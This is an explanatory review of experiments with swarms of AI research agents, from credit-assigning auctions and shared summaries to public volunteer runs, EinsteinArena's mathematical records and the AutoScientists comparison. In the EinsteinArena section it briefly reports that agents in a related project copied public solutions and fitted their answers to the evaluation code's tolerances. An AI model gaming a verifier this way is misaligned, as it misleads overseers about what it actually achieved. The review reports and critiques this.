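Here βᵢ measures how active the agent is overall, and γₖ how much work of this type all the agents do. The last term measures whether this agent leans toward this type of work more than the others do. It is based on zᵢ and wₖ, the positions of the agent and the task type on the same two-dimensional map. A similar equation for pairs of agents uses the same positions.

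The program updates these estimates after every 32 sessions, where a session is one activation of an agent. An agent can download them all in one request and use them to shortlist tasks and partners. Because the estimates are based on past counts, it then checks the board for current information, such as whether a task is still open.

In one run, agent 28 was considering a gap in a proof about polynomials. Its expected count was 2.96 for deriving new proofs and 1.24 for looking up existing results. The count for deriving was higher because the agents as a group were doing more of it. The last term, which reflects the agent's own leaning, was slightly negative for deriving (−0.07) and slightly positive for looking up (0.11). Agent 28 still chose to derive a proof, because the gap needed one.

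The estimates count both correct and incorrect work, and they influence the choices that produce the next counts. An agent that repeats whatever it did before can end up in a permanent role because of an early accident. Zhu and colleagues analyze this with a parameter ω that sets how closely an agent follows its past. The probability that an agent chooses a type of work is proportional to its past share of that type, raised to the power ω, times how suitable the work is.

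If an agent would choose the more suitable of two types of work 60% of the time when ignoring the summary, setting ω to 0.5 eventually raises that share to about 69%, which is a mild and useful specialization. When ω is 1 or higher, the agent drifts toward doing only one type, and above 1 it may be the less suitable one. In a simulation, 4 of 30 runs with ω = 2 headed for the less suitable type. Zhu and colleagues expect real swarms to have some protection from this, because a crowded type of work runs out of open tasks.

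The test of AgentCue used 32 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to answer 125 questions that required evidence from several documents, prove 100 algebra theorems in the proof-checking language Lean, and write patches for 10 tasks from open-source software projects. Each of the five repetitions began with 64 sessions without a summary, then continued in three separate copies. Agents in the "History only" copy never got the summary, agents in "Base" got it, and agents in "Pro" got it along with advice on interpreting it and extra checks to make when reviewing each other's work.

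| | History only | Base | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 57.4% | 59.5% |
| Theorems proved | 78.2% | 78.6% | 81.4% |
| Software tasks solved | 56% | 70% | 70% |

The difference between Base and History shows only what the summary contributed. The two groups differed by less than half a question and less than half a theorem, far too little to distinguish from chance. Pro did better on both, but its review checks might have helped even without a summary, and no group had the checks alone to test this.

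The software result is more promising. Agents solved 35 of 50 attempts with the summary and 28 without it. But scores varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for Base and 17 for History only. In five of the eight cases where Pro solved a task and History only didn't, History only had no final patch. The rules required the first candidate patch for a task to use another agent's work, so the summary may have helped mainly by leading agents to work they could build on.

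The summary did not clearly reduce reading. On the document questions, all three groups made about 25,000 requests to the board after the first 64 sessions, and Pro used 13% more input tokens than History only. On the theorems, Base agents read 5.3 of each other's results per session, compared with 4.7 for History only agents and 4.4 for Pro agents. A summary might save more reading in a larger swarm, but Zhu and colleagues have not yet tested it with 1,024 agents.

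### Bidding for the right to act

In an auction, each agent bids its own estimate of how useful it would be, and the highest bidder acts. This works only if the agents bid sensibly. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) train agents to do so with a method they call market-based post-training.

In the main test, three agents share control of one player in the game Minecraft and try to make an iron pickaxe. The Logger gathers wood, the Miner digs, and the Smith makes tools. Every turn, each agent bids 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 without seeing the others' bids. The highest bidder acts, with ties broken at random. The winning bid also sets the share of its credit that the agent passes back to the one that acted before it.

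For example, suppose the Miner bids 0.4 and digs up cobblestone, worth 4 points. The Smith then bids 0.8 and turns it into a stone pickaxe, worth 20 points, and the game ends. The Smith keeps 20% of its 20 points, which is 4, and passes 16 to the Miner. The Miner now has 20 points, keeps 60% of them, and passes 8 to whoever acted before. In general, if *r*ₜ is the reward on turn *t* and *b*ₜ the winning bid, the value of that turn is

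*v*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *b*ₜ₊₁*v*ₜ₊₁

and the agent keeps (1 − *b*ₜ)*v*ₜ. Training makes each agent more likely to repeat actions that earned it above-average credit. A high bid wins more turns but leaves less credit from each.

The agents learn to bid by replaying turns on which at least two of them bid above zero. A program restores the game to that turn, has the winner bid again until its bid is low enough for the runner-up to act instead, and lets the game continue to the end. Training then makes whichever of the winner's two bids led to more points more likely.

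Xu and colleagues compared these teams with a single agent that started from the same model and used the same amount of computing for training. Besides Minecraft, they tested robot navigation and "deep research". In navigation, separate agents handle turning, moving and stopping. In deep research, separate agents search a document collection, open pages and find text in them.

| | Single agent | Team with bidding |
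|---|---|---|
| Crafting, average reward (maximum 140) | 20.3 | 41.5 |
| Robot navigation, average reward | 0.52 | 1.23 |
| Deep research, correct answers | 9% | 21% |

The gains are large, though each team's three separately trained models had three times as many parameters in total as the single agent. To isolate the auction's effect, Xu and colleagues kept the trained crafting agents and changed only the rule for who acts. Turn-taking scored 23.8, and the best alternative, Graph-of-Agents, scored 25.4. This comparison favors the auction, because the agents had learned to act under it. But a new team trained with turn-taking from the start reached only about 15, compared with about 42 for bidding. A team that used the auction but divided the credit at random reached 31, so the bids seem to help both in choosing who acts and in training the agents.

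Larger teams did better without further training. When the team grew from three agents to 12, with four copies of each, the share of game worlds where at least one of three attempts produced a stone pickaxe rose from 69% to 94%. Larger teams also lost less when agents dropped out. With a dropout probability of 90%, the team of 12 averaged about 33 points, while the team of three averaged 19.

Spare copies of each agent could alone explain much of this. If each agent is independently unavailable 90% of the time, a role with one agent is covered 10% of the time, and a role with four is covered 34% of the time. The test varied the number of agents but not the rule for choosing among them, so it can't show how much the auction contributed.

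### From these tasks to experiments

Neither system has run machine learning experiments of the kind in Autoresearch. "Deep research" here means answering questions from existing documents. AgentCue's agents also had a fixed list of questions, theorems and software tasks, and could see which ones were still open. Research agents have to come up with the ideas themselves, and much of the duplication arises at that step.

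AgentCue's categories are also too broad to prevent duplicate experiments. Two agents testing the same learning rate would both count as doing optimizer work, and the summary wouldn't show the overlap. The summary could still help an agent find a suitable partner or reviewer.

Bidding suits agents that have to share something, such as a robot or a single expensive GPU server. Six agents that each have a GPU don't need to take turns, but they could bid for ideas instead. Training them to bid would be slow. A Minecraft game has 120 decisions, and 120 five-minute experiments take ten hours, so replaying from one early decision to compare two bids could take nearly ten more. The replay would be easy to set up because Git can restore any earlier version of the program. Xu and colleagues also note that their method needs reliable scores, which val_bpb provides only if the differences are larger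 than the noise.

Zhang and colleagues' tests are closer to experimental research, because their agents repeatedly change a program and measure the result. When the researchers stopped the planner from assigning work, progress over the next 100 million tokens fell by 10% to 84%, depending on the task and the starting point. Agents repeatedly built the same feature. But these agents also couldn't read each other's results, so the drop reflects the lack of both a planner and a shared board.

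*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested three peer agents on machine learning tasks. The agents worked in parallel on one machine and could broadcast messages to each other, but they did not do significantly better than one agent. Running agents in parallel raised the score of the best submission, but the agents were not good enough at recognizing which submission that was, so the one they finally chose was about as good as a single agent's.

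## Public runs on volunteers' machines

Since early 2026, several groups have run research swarms in public, often inviting anyone with a spare GPU to join. These runs had more agents than most laboratory tests, but nobody set them up to measure what cooperation adds. Like medical case reports, they describe what happened once under uncontrolled conditions.

### Karpathy's eight agents

The earliest of these trials used no volunteers. In February 2026, shortly before releasing Autoresearch, Karpathy put eight agents to work on nanochat, each with its own GPU. Four ran on Anthropic's Claude and four on OpenAI's Codex. According to the blog post *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*, the agents had to remove the logit softcap without making the model worse. The softcap squeezes the model's raw scores for the next token into a fixed range.

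Karpathy tried several ways of organizing the agents. In one, they worked independently, and in another, a "chief scientist" agent gave jobs to junior ones. Each line of research had its own Git branch, and he kept all the sessions open side by side so he could watch any agent and take over its work.

Running eight agents at once caused little trouble, but their experiments were poor. They skipped strong baselines, tried variations that made little sense, and ignored differences in training time. One agent reported that a wider network had a lower validation loss, and Karpathy had to explain that a bigger network trained for longer nearly always does when data is plentiful. He found the agents "very good at implementing any given well-scoped and described idea" but bad at coming up with ideas.

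Autoresearch's fixed five-minute training time guards against that mistake, so a good rule can replace some of the judgment the agents lacked.

The verdict is one expert's impression, based on one task and the models available in early 2026. The post gives no scores for the different ways of organizing the agents, so it is unclear whether the chief scientist helped. Neither of the two arrangements it describes is a swarm of equals reading each other's results.

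### Hyperspace's first night

Hyperspace is the clearest public case of research by gossip. On the night of 8–9 March 2026, 35 agents on its network ran 333 experiments without supervision. Accounts differ on what the agents studied, but according to Hyperspace's own repository, they trained small language models on astrophysics papers. The papers were only text for the models to learn to predict, and the agents did no astrophysics. The repository also contains a second project using simple stories, which may have added to the confusion.

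These are the top five agents in Hyperspace's report of the night. Validation loss, like val_bpb, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text.

| Hardware | Validation loss | Runs | Change credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.9966 | 564 | High learning rate, much more text |
| CPU | 2.5086 | 49 | RMSNorm, Xavier initialization, longer training |
| CPU | 2.7734 | 22 | Higher learning rate |
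| CPU | 2.7995 | 2 | Longer training |
| Apple M4 Pro | 2.9980 | 10 | Kaiming initialization |

The first agent's 564 runs exceed the supposed total for all 35 agents. At five minutes each, they would take 47 hours, so the count probably includes shorter runs or runs from outside that night. The agent's large lead is mostly due to its hardware.

The last row shows the finding that Hyperspace presents as proof of cooperation. It concerns Kaiming initialization, a rule for choosing a network's random starting weights. Each unit in a layer multiplies its *n* inputs by weights and adds the results, and in many networks it then replaces a negative total with zero. If the weights have a variance of 2/*n*, the signal stays about equally strong from layer to layer. With a variance of 1/*n*, the signal's average square would halve at every layer and be about 4,000 times smaller after twelve layers.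 An agent tried the rule, and its loss fell by 21% in one run.

Its machine then broadcast the result to peers over GossipSub. Hyperspace's agents read their peers' findings before choosing their next experiment, and they can copy a better configuration and change it further. VentureBeat, citing Hyperspace's chief executive, Varun Mathur, reports that 23 other agents adopted the idea within hours.

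That number is doubtful. Hyperspace also counts the night's experiments by type of change, and 23 of them tested Kaiming initialization. At least one of those must have been the original run, so other agents ran at most 22. Somebody may have mistaken a count of experiments for a count of agents. Or some agents may have copied the rule along with a peer's other settings, or written it into a hypothesis that they never tested. Neither account gives the adopters' scores before and after the change, so readers can't tell how much it helped.

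Some agents might also have tried Kaiming initialization without hearing about it. In the *AutoScientists* run without shared results, most agents found the same first improvement independently. Measuring the effect of gossip would require knowing how many of Hyperspace's agents would have tried Kaiming initialization on their own.

### What a rediscovery is worth

Critics objected that the finding was old. PulseAugur's machine-written *Hyperspace AGI project's 'discovery' is a decade-old deep learning technique* summarizes one critique, noting that software libraries have included Kaiming initialization since 2015. The critic found the networking impressive but called the project a "parallel random search engine" with strong branding.

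The objection is right about novelty. Kaiming initialization appears many times in language models' training data, so an agent that proposes it is recalling a textbook method. The same is true of RMSNorm and tied embeddings. VentureBeat reports that the agents rediscovered these two techniques in 17 hours, while human researchers took nearly eight years to formalize such milestones, but the agents already had the results of those eight years in their training data.

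The agents may have had even less to discover than that. Hyperspace's description of the research loop gives switching to RMSNorm as an example of a hypothesis. Its list of software changes for 9 March includes new "experiment mutations" for large GPUs, which suggests that programmers wrote at least some of the options the agents chose from.

Rediscovering a known technique can still be a useful test of whether a swarm finds and shares improvements. Kaiming initialization often helps a network that lacks it, so a swarm that failed to find it or pass it on would have a fault. Hyperspace's agents appear to have passed this test. However, the 21% gain depended on a starting program that lacked a standard technique, and agents starting from a well-tuned program would not have had such an easy improvement to find.

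Hyperspace grew quickly after that night. An hourly snapshot from 11 March shows 67 agents and 1,369 experiments. It lists five areas of research as active, but records only 13 experiments on web search and none on finance. PulseAugur gives a later claim of 660 agents and 27,000 experiments, or about 41 per agent.

The published procedure does little to check these results. Agents write up their findings as papers, which other agents score from 1 to 10. A paper that scores 8 or more counts as a "breakthrough" and inspires further experiments. The procedure doesn't require reviewers to rerun the experiments. The network also gives its machines a matrix calculation about every 90 seconds, but a correct answer proves only that a machine did that calculation.

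### autoresearch@home

The autoresearch@home project stayed closer to Karpathy's program. Each agent runs the same five-minute loop on its owner's GPU and publishes the outcome, and any script that beats the current best becomes everyone's new starting point. According to Baggio's *Autoresearch@home*, one purpose of the shared memory is to avoid duplicate work.

That memory is stored on a central service called Ensue, while the code was meant to go to GitHub. The makers say every result includes its full source code, which would let anyone reproduce it. But an early visitor who followed the links to the agents' code changes found only missing pages.

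The fullest published counts come from *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents*, a condensed article by Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing. The project grew from 13 agents to about 80 in four days, and together they ran about 2,300 experiments.

The project was smaller than the number of agents suggests. At five minutes each, 2,300 experiments take about 192 hours of training, which two GPUs running continuously could do in the same four days. Most of the agents must have contributed briefly or spent much of their time on other things. The busiest agent ran 188 experiments in one day, or nearly 16 hours of training.

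The agents also took on different roles, although nobody had assigned any. The clearest split was between agents that ran new experiments and agents that repeated earlier ones, but there was also a statistician and a "meta-analyst" that studied the collected results. The agents may have chosen these roles themselves. However, each agent had an owner, and an instruction such as "check whether these gains are real" would also have produced a statistician. The article doesn't include the owners' instructions.

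Another agent wrote 5,895 hypotheses and tested none of them. Testing them all would have taken one GPU about 20 days. Together, the agents also left more than 1,000 ideas about the training data untested, such as changing the order in which the model reads it. Adding an idea to a shared board takes very little effort, but agents reading the board then have to find the few worth testing among thousands.

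The largest gain that the article lists, 0.007 in val_bpb, came from halving the batch size so that the model could take more training steps. Karpathy's single agent had already found this. Three smaller changes together improved val_bpb by about 0.004. Two of them adjusted the initial weights or their scaling, and the third let the model learn the strength of a connection. The agents also settled on a 12-layer model. A 16-layer version had 84% more parameters but completed 23% fewer training steps in its five-minute run and scored worse.

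The statistician ran 100 experiments to see how much the score changes with the random seed, and found a variation of about 0.002. This may be the project's most valuable result. The batch-size gain is well above that variation, but the three smaller changes average little more than 0.001 each, so a single run could not reliably show that any one of them helped. According to the article, many of the claimed improvements may be noise. Since the whole swarm built on each new best-scoring version, it probably built on some that had scored well by luck.

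The list of failures also needs careful reading. Weight tying, in which a model uses the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, raised val_bpb to 3.216. The usual score is around 1, so that model had learned very little. A programming error or an unsuitable starting scale could explain this better than the technique itself, which Hyperspace's agents counted among their successes as "tied embeddings".

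### EinsteinArena

The problem of random seeds doesn't arise in mathematics. On 19 March 2026, researchers from Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI opened EinsteinArena, a website where anyone's agents can work on open mathematical problems. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site works and what the agents found.

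Each problem has a verifier, a public program that scores proposed solutions. Agents can run it on their own machines before they submit. The site also publishes the best solutions, and each problem has a forum where agents share ideas and failures. To take first place, a solution has to beat the leader by a set minimum, so that rounding differences don't change the ranking.

By May 2026, Bianchi and colleagues counted new records on 11 of 15 problems. Six of them show how much the gains vary.

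| Problem | Previous best | EinsteinArena |
|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 604 |
| Flat polynomials (lower is better) | 1.34093 | 1.28093 |
| Prime number theorem (higher is better) | 0.92129 | 0.99490 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9626 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380876 | 0.380871 |
| Tammes problem, 50 points (higher is better) | 0.5134719 | 0.5134721 |

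The abstract calls all 11 results "better than any previous human or AI solutions". This is doubtful for the prime number theorem problem. Bianchi and colleagues write elsewhere that they chose it partly because people already had much better solutions, and 0.92129 is only the previous best by an AI system.

Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) reports that the company's internal agents found the Erdős result. More than ten outside agents then submitted 22 constructions and opened 37 discussions without beating it. Another AI system, SimpleTES, has since reached 0.380868. Together AI's list from April also has 11 records, but two differ from those in the paper.

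### From 593 spheres to 604

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in a plane and 12 for spheres in three dimensions. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 582 spheres for about 40 years. The mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov raised this to 592 in 2022, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve later raised it to 593.

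The task on EinsteinArena was to arrange 594 spheres. If the spheres have radius 1, their centers lie at distance 2 from the middle and must be at least 2 apart, which means that the inner product of any two center vectors is at most 2. A pass-or-fail check of this condition wouldn't show agents whether they were getting closer to a valid arrangement, so the verifier adds up all the overlaps, and the agents try to reduce the sum to zero.

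For a while, several agents made small improvements to an arrangement with a total overlap of about 0.156. On 8 April, the agent alpha_omega_agents submitted a very different one with an overlap of 0.0119, and others began refining it within hours. KawaiiCorgi replaced the verifier's score with one that was easier to minimize, based on the square of the difference between each inner product and 2. A standard least-squares method then reduced the overlap to around 10⁻⁵⁰.

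That was still not zero, and the original verifier could not measure such small numbers. Together AI rewrote the verifier overnight, eventually using 80-digit arithmetic. KawaiiCorgi then found that most of the inner products were almost whole numbers. It rounded the values, which turned the approximate arrangement into an exact one with 594 spheres.

Bianchi and colleagues write that they "had agents build on" the result, so the researchers themselves started the work that added the remaining ten spheres. The rounding method soon led to 600 spheres. An agent then found that all the arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres shared the same 496 vectors. It kept these and added 108 new ones, using rotated axes in the last three dimensions and coordinates involving √2.

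A reader can check parts of this construction by hand. For example, 96 of the new vectors combine two of the first eight coordinates with one of the rotated axes. Their inner product with any of the shared vectors that extend into the last three dimensions is at most 1 + 2√2/3, or about 1.94, just under the limit.

Other researchers have accepted the record. *Structure of kissing arrangements in ℝ¹²* (2026) cites it as an example of progress by machine. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) credits EinsteinArena with the whole step from 593 to 604, but the open competition produced only the first of those 11 extra spheres.

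### Who built on whose work

The 594-sphere arrangement is the best evidence from any of these runs that agents used each other's findings. KawaiiCorgi started from the construction by alpha_omega_agents, and the refined versions kept the same pattern of 17,088 touching or nearly touching pairs. Two independent searches would be very unlikely to find the same pattern.

Bianchi and colleagues also draw family trees of all the submissions, but these trees are weaker evidence. A program describes each kissing-number submission by 140 features and links it to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a threshold the researchers chose by hand. Similar solutions that two agents reached separately would therefore look like parent and child.

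Human help is even harder to trace. EinsteinArena has no submission form for people, which Bianchi and colleagues say helps ensure that the leaderboard reflects what agents can do. But an agent's owner can advise it, and the site doesn't require owners to identify themselves. Together AI reports that the student behind ClaudeExplorer actively worked with Claude on the second autocorrelation inequality.

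The student's advice seems to have mattered. The problem asks for a function that makes a ratio *A*/*B* as large as possible. Dinkelbach's method replaces the ratio with *A* − λ*B*, where λ is the best ratio so far, and updates λ after each round. Bianchi and colleagues describe this as a key method that emerged among the agents, but a participant's account, *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* (2026), lists it among the human contributions, along with knowing when to give up on an approach.

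The size of that record also depends on which earlier result it is compared with. Together AI's *EinsteinArena new SOTA* mentions a system called ImprovEvolve, which had a reported score of 0.96258 but no published solution. ClaudeExplorer's final score of 0.962643 is only 0.00006 higher.

Agents can score well on a public verifier without finding a new or valid solution. In auto-discovery, a project that grew out of autoresearch@home, agents could copy the best solutions from public repositories and adapt their answers to the tolerances in the evaluation code, according to Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing. Bianchi and colleagues say they often had to strengthen their verifiers to reject invalid solutions. Their verifier for the prime number theorem still tests its main condition at ten million random points, so a high score does not prove that the condition holds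 everywhere.

EinsteinArena's database keeps only submissions that improve an agent's own best score. Failed attempts are recorded only if an agent describes them in the forum, so nobody can work out how many attempts a record took. This makes it hard to compare the site with a single agent given the same resources.

### The missing comparison

The public runs show that agents belonging to strangers can work on a common problem for days without anyone assigning the work. In EinsteinArena, agents working this way also produced a new, exact result. None of the projects had a control group, so it is unclear how much of their progress came from communication and how much from having many attempts.

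autoresearch@home could have run such a control with only one agent and two GPUs, which could have completed about 2,300 experiments from the same starting script in the same four days. If that agent's final model had been as good as the group's, the other 80 agents' shared memory would have added little. Hyperspace could have cut half of its machines off from gossip for a night and counted how many machines in each half tried Kaiming initialization. EinsteinArena could have given some agents the problem and the verifier but hidden the forum and other agents' solutions.

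Even the kissing-number result doesn't settle this, because Alpha_omega_agents was still improving its own arrangement when KawaiiCorgi finished it, and might have reached 594 alone a few days later. The choice of cases is also biased toward successes, because owners have little reason to write about a public swarm that finds nothing.

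## A controlled comparison with a single agent: AutoScientists

Shanghua Gao, Ada Fang and Marinka Zitnik ran a controlled comparison, which the public projects lacked. In *AutoScientists*, published in May 2026 and revised in November, they tested their system, which has no orchestrator, against a single agent running Karpathy's Autoresearch. Both had the same budget for experiments but not for tokens.

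### How the swarm works

The swarm normally has nine agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Six experimenters change the program and run it. Three analysts study the record and propose what to try next, but run no experiments themselves. All nine use a shared board that holds the champion, a log of every experiment, a queue of proposals for each team, a dead-end register and a discussion forum. To limit how much it reads, an agent first fetches a list of the board's contents, then opens only the items it needs.

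The agents start without teams. A message on the forum opens a discussion in which each agent suggests research directions, ranks its hypotheses by expected gain, and comments on earlier posts. The agents also vote on whether to continue the discussion. Once a majority votes to stop, one of the analysts writes the list of teams. In one run on Karpathy's training script, the agents took 12 posts to settle on three teams, for architecture, training schedule and throughput.

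On each turn, an analyst must check every number in the champion's code against the log to find settings that nobody has varied. It must also calculate how much past experiments in each direction changed the score. Directions with fewer than three experiments get a bonus, and those with effects smaller than the noise move down the queue.

The analyst then adds two proposals, which must take different directions. At least one must be bold, such as changing the number of parameters by at least 10% or fixing a confirmed bug. An analyst with no bold idea has to explain why on the forum. The analyst may propose something listed in the dead-end register only if it states what is different this time. After a change succeeds, the analyst must ask which property made it work and look for another way to use it.

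Once other agents have had a chance to criticize a proposal, an experimenter can claim it from the queue. The board rejects any claim based on an outdated copy of the queue, so two experimenters can't claim the same proposal.

A new program doesn't become the champion just because it scored better once. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score when the same program runs with different random seeds. A program that beats the champion by more than 2σ replaces it immediately. If the margin is smaller, the experimenter runs the program again with a second seed, and both runs have to beat the champion. These repeats also supply the estimate of σ:

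σ = √[ Σ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)² / 2*n* ]

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two scores of one program, and *n* is the number of programs that have run twice. The agents use a cautious default until they have three pairs, and they stop updating the estimate after five pairs.

This is stricter than Autoresearch's rule, which uses only one run, but it still accepts many useless changes. If the champion's recorded score equals its true average, a change with no effect will beat it by more than 2σ about 2% of the time and by a smaller margin about 48% of the time. Half of the changes with the smaller margin will pass the repeat run, so about 26% of useless changes are accepted, compared with 50% under Autoresearch's rule. The real share is probably lower for both, because most changes do harm and a champion's recorded score is usually slightly better than its true average.

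An analyst reopens the discussion when recent experiments have brought no improvement or the proposals have become too similar. The agents can then merge, split or close teams and move members between them.

The choice of experiments in AutoScientists is decentralized, but other parts of the system remain central. A program wakes the agents in a fixed rotation. The analyst whose name comes last alphabetically among those who joined the discussion always writes the team list. This rule is only meant to ensure that exactly one agent writes the list, but that agent still has to turn the discussion into a decision. The swarm also keeps its records on a single board, and the rules that shape the analysts' proposals come from Gao, Fang and Zitnik.

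### Twenty-four biomedical tasks

The broadest test used BioML-Bench, a set of 24 machine learning tasks such as finding cancer in tissue images and predicting how drug molecules behave. Each system had one H100 GPU for four hours per task, or 16 hours for each of the four imaging tasks. With only one GPU, the swarm had to run its GPU experiments one at a time, so any advantage had to come from choosing better experiments. A system's score on each task is the percentage of leaderboard entries its final model beat.

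| Type of task | Number of tasks | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical imaging | 4 | 39.6% | 45.8% |
| Drug discovery | 9 | 46.2% | 64.5% |
| Protein engineering | 6 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Single-cell biology | 5 | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| All | 24 | 66.1% | 74.4% |

The overall averages have standard errors of 7.4 points for the single agent and 6.2 for the swarm. Much of that uncertainty comes from some tasks being harder than others for both systems, so comparing them task by task is fairer. The swarm had the higher percentile on seven tasks and the single agent on three, and they tied on the other 14. The average difference is 8.3 points with a standard error of 5.2, which is encouraging but could well be due to chance.

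Three drug discovery tasks account for nearly all of the difference. Across the other 21 tasks, the gains and losses almost cancel out.

The percentiles also exaggerate small differences, because some of the leaderboards are very short. One of the three tasks is to predict which molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. A model's score is the probability that it ranks a random molecule that can pass above a random one that can't. The swarm scored 0.920 and the single agent 0.909, and that difference of 0.011 separated the 75th percentile from the 25th. By the tasks' own scores, the swarm did better on 15 tasks and the single agent on nine.

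Another of the three tasks is predicting which molecules block hERG, a channel in heart cells that new drugs should not block. The swarm scored 0.867, which put it at the 86th percentile, compared with 0.800 and the 14th percentile for the single agent. In repeated runs, however, the swarm averaged 0.853, which is still above the single agent's score but suggests that the run in the benchmark table was lucky.

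### Karpathy's training script

The second test used Karpathy's own task on an H100. Starting from the original script, the swarm reached a val_bpb of about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. *AutoScientists* therefore describes the swarm as 1.9 times as fast.

This ratio is sensitive to small differences in score, because progress slows as the script improves and a tiny difference can correspond to dozens of experiments. After 50 experiments each, the swarm had reached 0.9777 and the single agent 0.9790. The difference of 0.0013 is less than two standard deviations, which Gao, Fang and Zitnik put at about 0.0015. Three separate runs of the full swarm ended between 0.9777 and 0.9795, a range that includes the single agent's score.

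The single agent also caught up, finishing at 0.9773 after 83 experiments, while the swarm finished at 0.9777 after 71. The difference is too small to show that the single agent did better, and the runs had different lengths. But if the swarm has an advantage from this starting point, it is in speed rather than in the final result.

Even the speed advantage varies between accounts of the swarm's runs. In one account, the swarm reached 0.9777 by about experiment 45. In the detailed log of what appears to be another run, it reached that score at experiment 54, and its best score before that was 0.9796. In that run, the swarm was slightly behind the single agent after 50 experiments, and it reached 0.978 about 1.2 times as fast as the single agent, instead of 1.9 times.

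The two sides may not have started from the same score either. Both supposedly began at 0.998, but the unmodified script scored 0.9948 in the same log. The single agent's 83 experiments and 15 accepted changes also match the chart that Karpathy published with Autoresearch, so its curve may come from his run rather than a new one. If so, the two sides probably used different machines, and the swarm began about 0.003 ahead, which is more than twice its lead after 50 experiments.

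The log also shows where the improvement came from. Seven changes lowered val_bpb by 0.0171 in total.

| Change | Reduction in val_bpb |
|---|---|
| Halve the batch size | 0.0090 |
| Make the model wider | 0.0036 |
| Use four steps instead of five in part of the optimizer | 0.0011 |
| Shorten the attention window in some layers | 0.0005 |
| Shorten it again | 0.0004 |
| Remove a 2% safety margin in the optimizer | 0.0006 |
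| Remove one of the eight layers | 0.0019 |

More than half of the gain came from halving the batch size, which Karpathy's lone agent and the volunteers' agents had also found. Three of the other changes each improved the result by less than one σ. They passed the second-seed test, but about a quarter of changes with no effect would pass it too.

The log contains evidence that teams built on each other's results. The schedule team made the final change, removing a layer, which succeeded on a model that the architecture team had widened. Earlier, when agents cut the narrower model from eight layers to six, val_bpb rose by 0.028.

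### Starting from a tuned champion

A second comparison gave a stronger result. Both systems started from the swarm's champion, which scored 0.9777, and received the swarm's dead-end register. The swarm accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730. The single agent accepted none in 100, and its best attempt scored 0.9783.

One of the seven only recalibrated the starting champion's score against the noise floor. The other six were real changes to the program, including changes to the initial weights, the final learning rate and how the software compiles the model. The total drop of 0.0047 is still more than six times σ, too large to be explained by the noise of a single training run.

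*AutoScientists* attributes this to the swarm's wider range of ideas. The swarm's first improvement changed the order of two operations in the attention mechanism. The single agent never proposed this change in 100 attempts and kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. Karpathy had conceded that an agent falls back on tuning numbers in this way when it lacks more specific instructions.

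But the swarm's agents had more specific instructions. They had to look for untested settings, propose something bold and avoid pushing repeatedly in the same direction. A single agent could follow all of these rules, but the one in this test didn't get them. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of nine agents from the benefit of better instructions.

The starting point may also have favored the swarm, because both systems began with the swarm's own champion and its notes on what had failed. Starting both from the single agent's 0.9773 and its notes would test whether this mattered. Each system also had only one run, and the single agent might not get stuck in another.

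### Predicting the effects of mutations

The most repeated comparison uses ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory experiments, called assays, that measure how mutations change what a protein does. A program predicts those effects, and its score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured rankings, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly.

Both systems started from Kermut, the best existing method, and tried to improve it on one assay, which measures how tightly mutated versions of the coronavirus's spike protein bind to ACE2, the receptor the virus uses to enter human cells. Kermut alone scores 0.747. Over three runs each, with equal numbers of experiments, the swarm averaged 0.838 (spread 0.004) and the single agent 0.809 (spread 0.006).

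Here the difference is much larger than the variation between runs, so this is the most convincing evidence that the swarm can choose better experiments. The single agent still achieved about two thirds of the swarm's improvement over Kermut. The 12.5% improvement in the abstract compares the best of the swarm's three runs with Kermut, not with the single agent.

The swarm's best method averages three statistical models and adds predictions from 15 existing programs. Before training, it rescales the measured effects by rank so that they follow a bell curve. Gao, Fang and Zitnik then applied the method unchanged to all 217 assays in the benchmark. Its average correlation was 0.700, compared with 0.657 for Kermut, but its average squared error was also slightly higher, at 0.611 compared with 0.605.

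The agents worked on only one of the 217 assays, so this result shows that the method wasn't just fitted to that one. But AutoScientists didn't test the single agent's methods on the other assays, so the result compares the swarm's method only with Kermut. It doesn't show that the swarm's discoveries generalize better than a single agent's.

### Removing parts of the swarm

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed. Gao, Fang and Zitnik tested four reduced versions of the swarm:

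- **No analysts:** the experimenters take over the analysts' work.
- **No feedback:** agents share results but can't comment on each other's proposals or findings.
- **Predefined teams:** the teams stay as they were set at the start.
- **Independent agents:** six experimenters work alone, with no shared board and no communication.

The table compares their results with the single agent's on four tasks. Higher is better on the first three tasks, and lower is better on the last.

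| Task | Full swarm | No analysts | No feedback | Predefined teams | Independent agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hERG blocking | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.853 | 0.800 |
| Communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.858 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.435 | 0.708 |
| Binding to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.813 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.836 |
| Karpathy's script (val_bpb) | 0.9777 | 0.9817 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 | 0.9790 |

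The full swarm performed best on every task, and a different part mattered most on each. On Karpathy's script, predefined teams and independent agents did equally badly. *AutoScientists* concludes that the four parts solve different problems. That is plausible, but with only four tasks and one run per version, chance could also explain why the part that appears to matter most changes from task to task.

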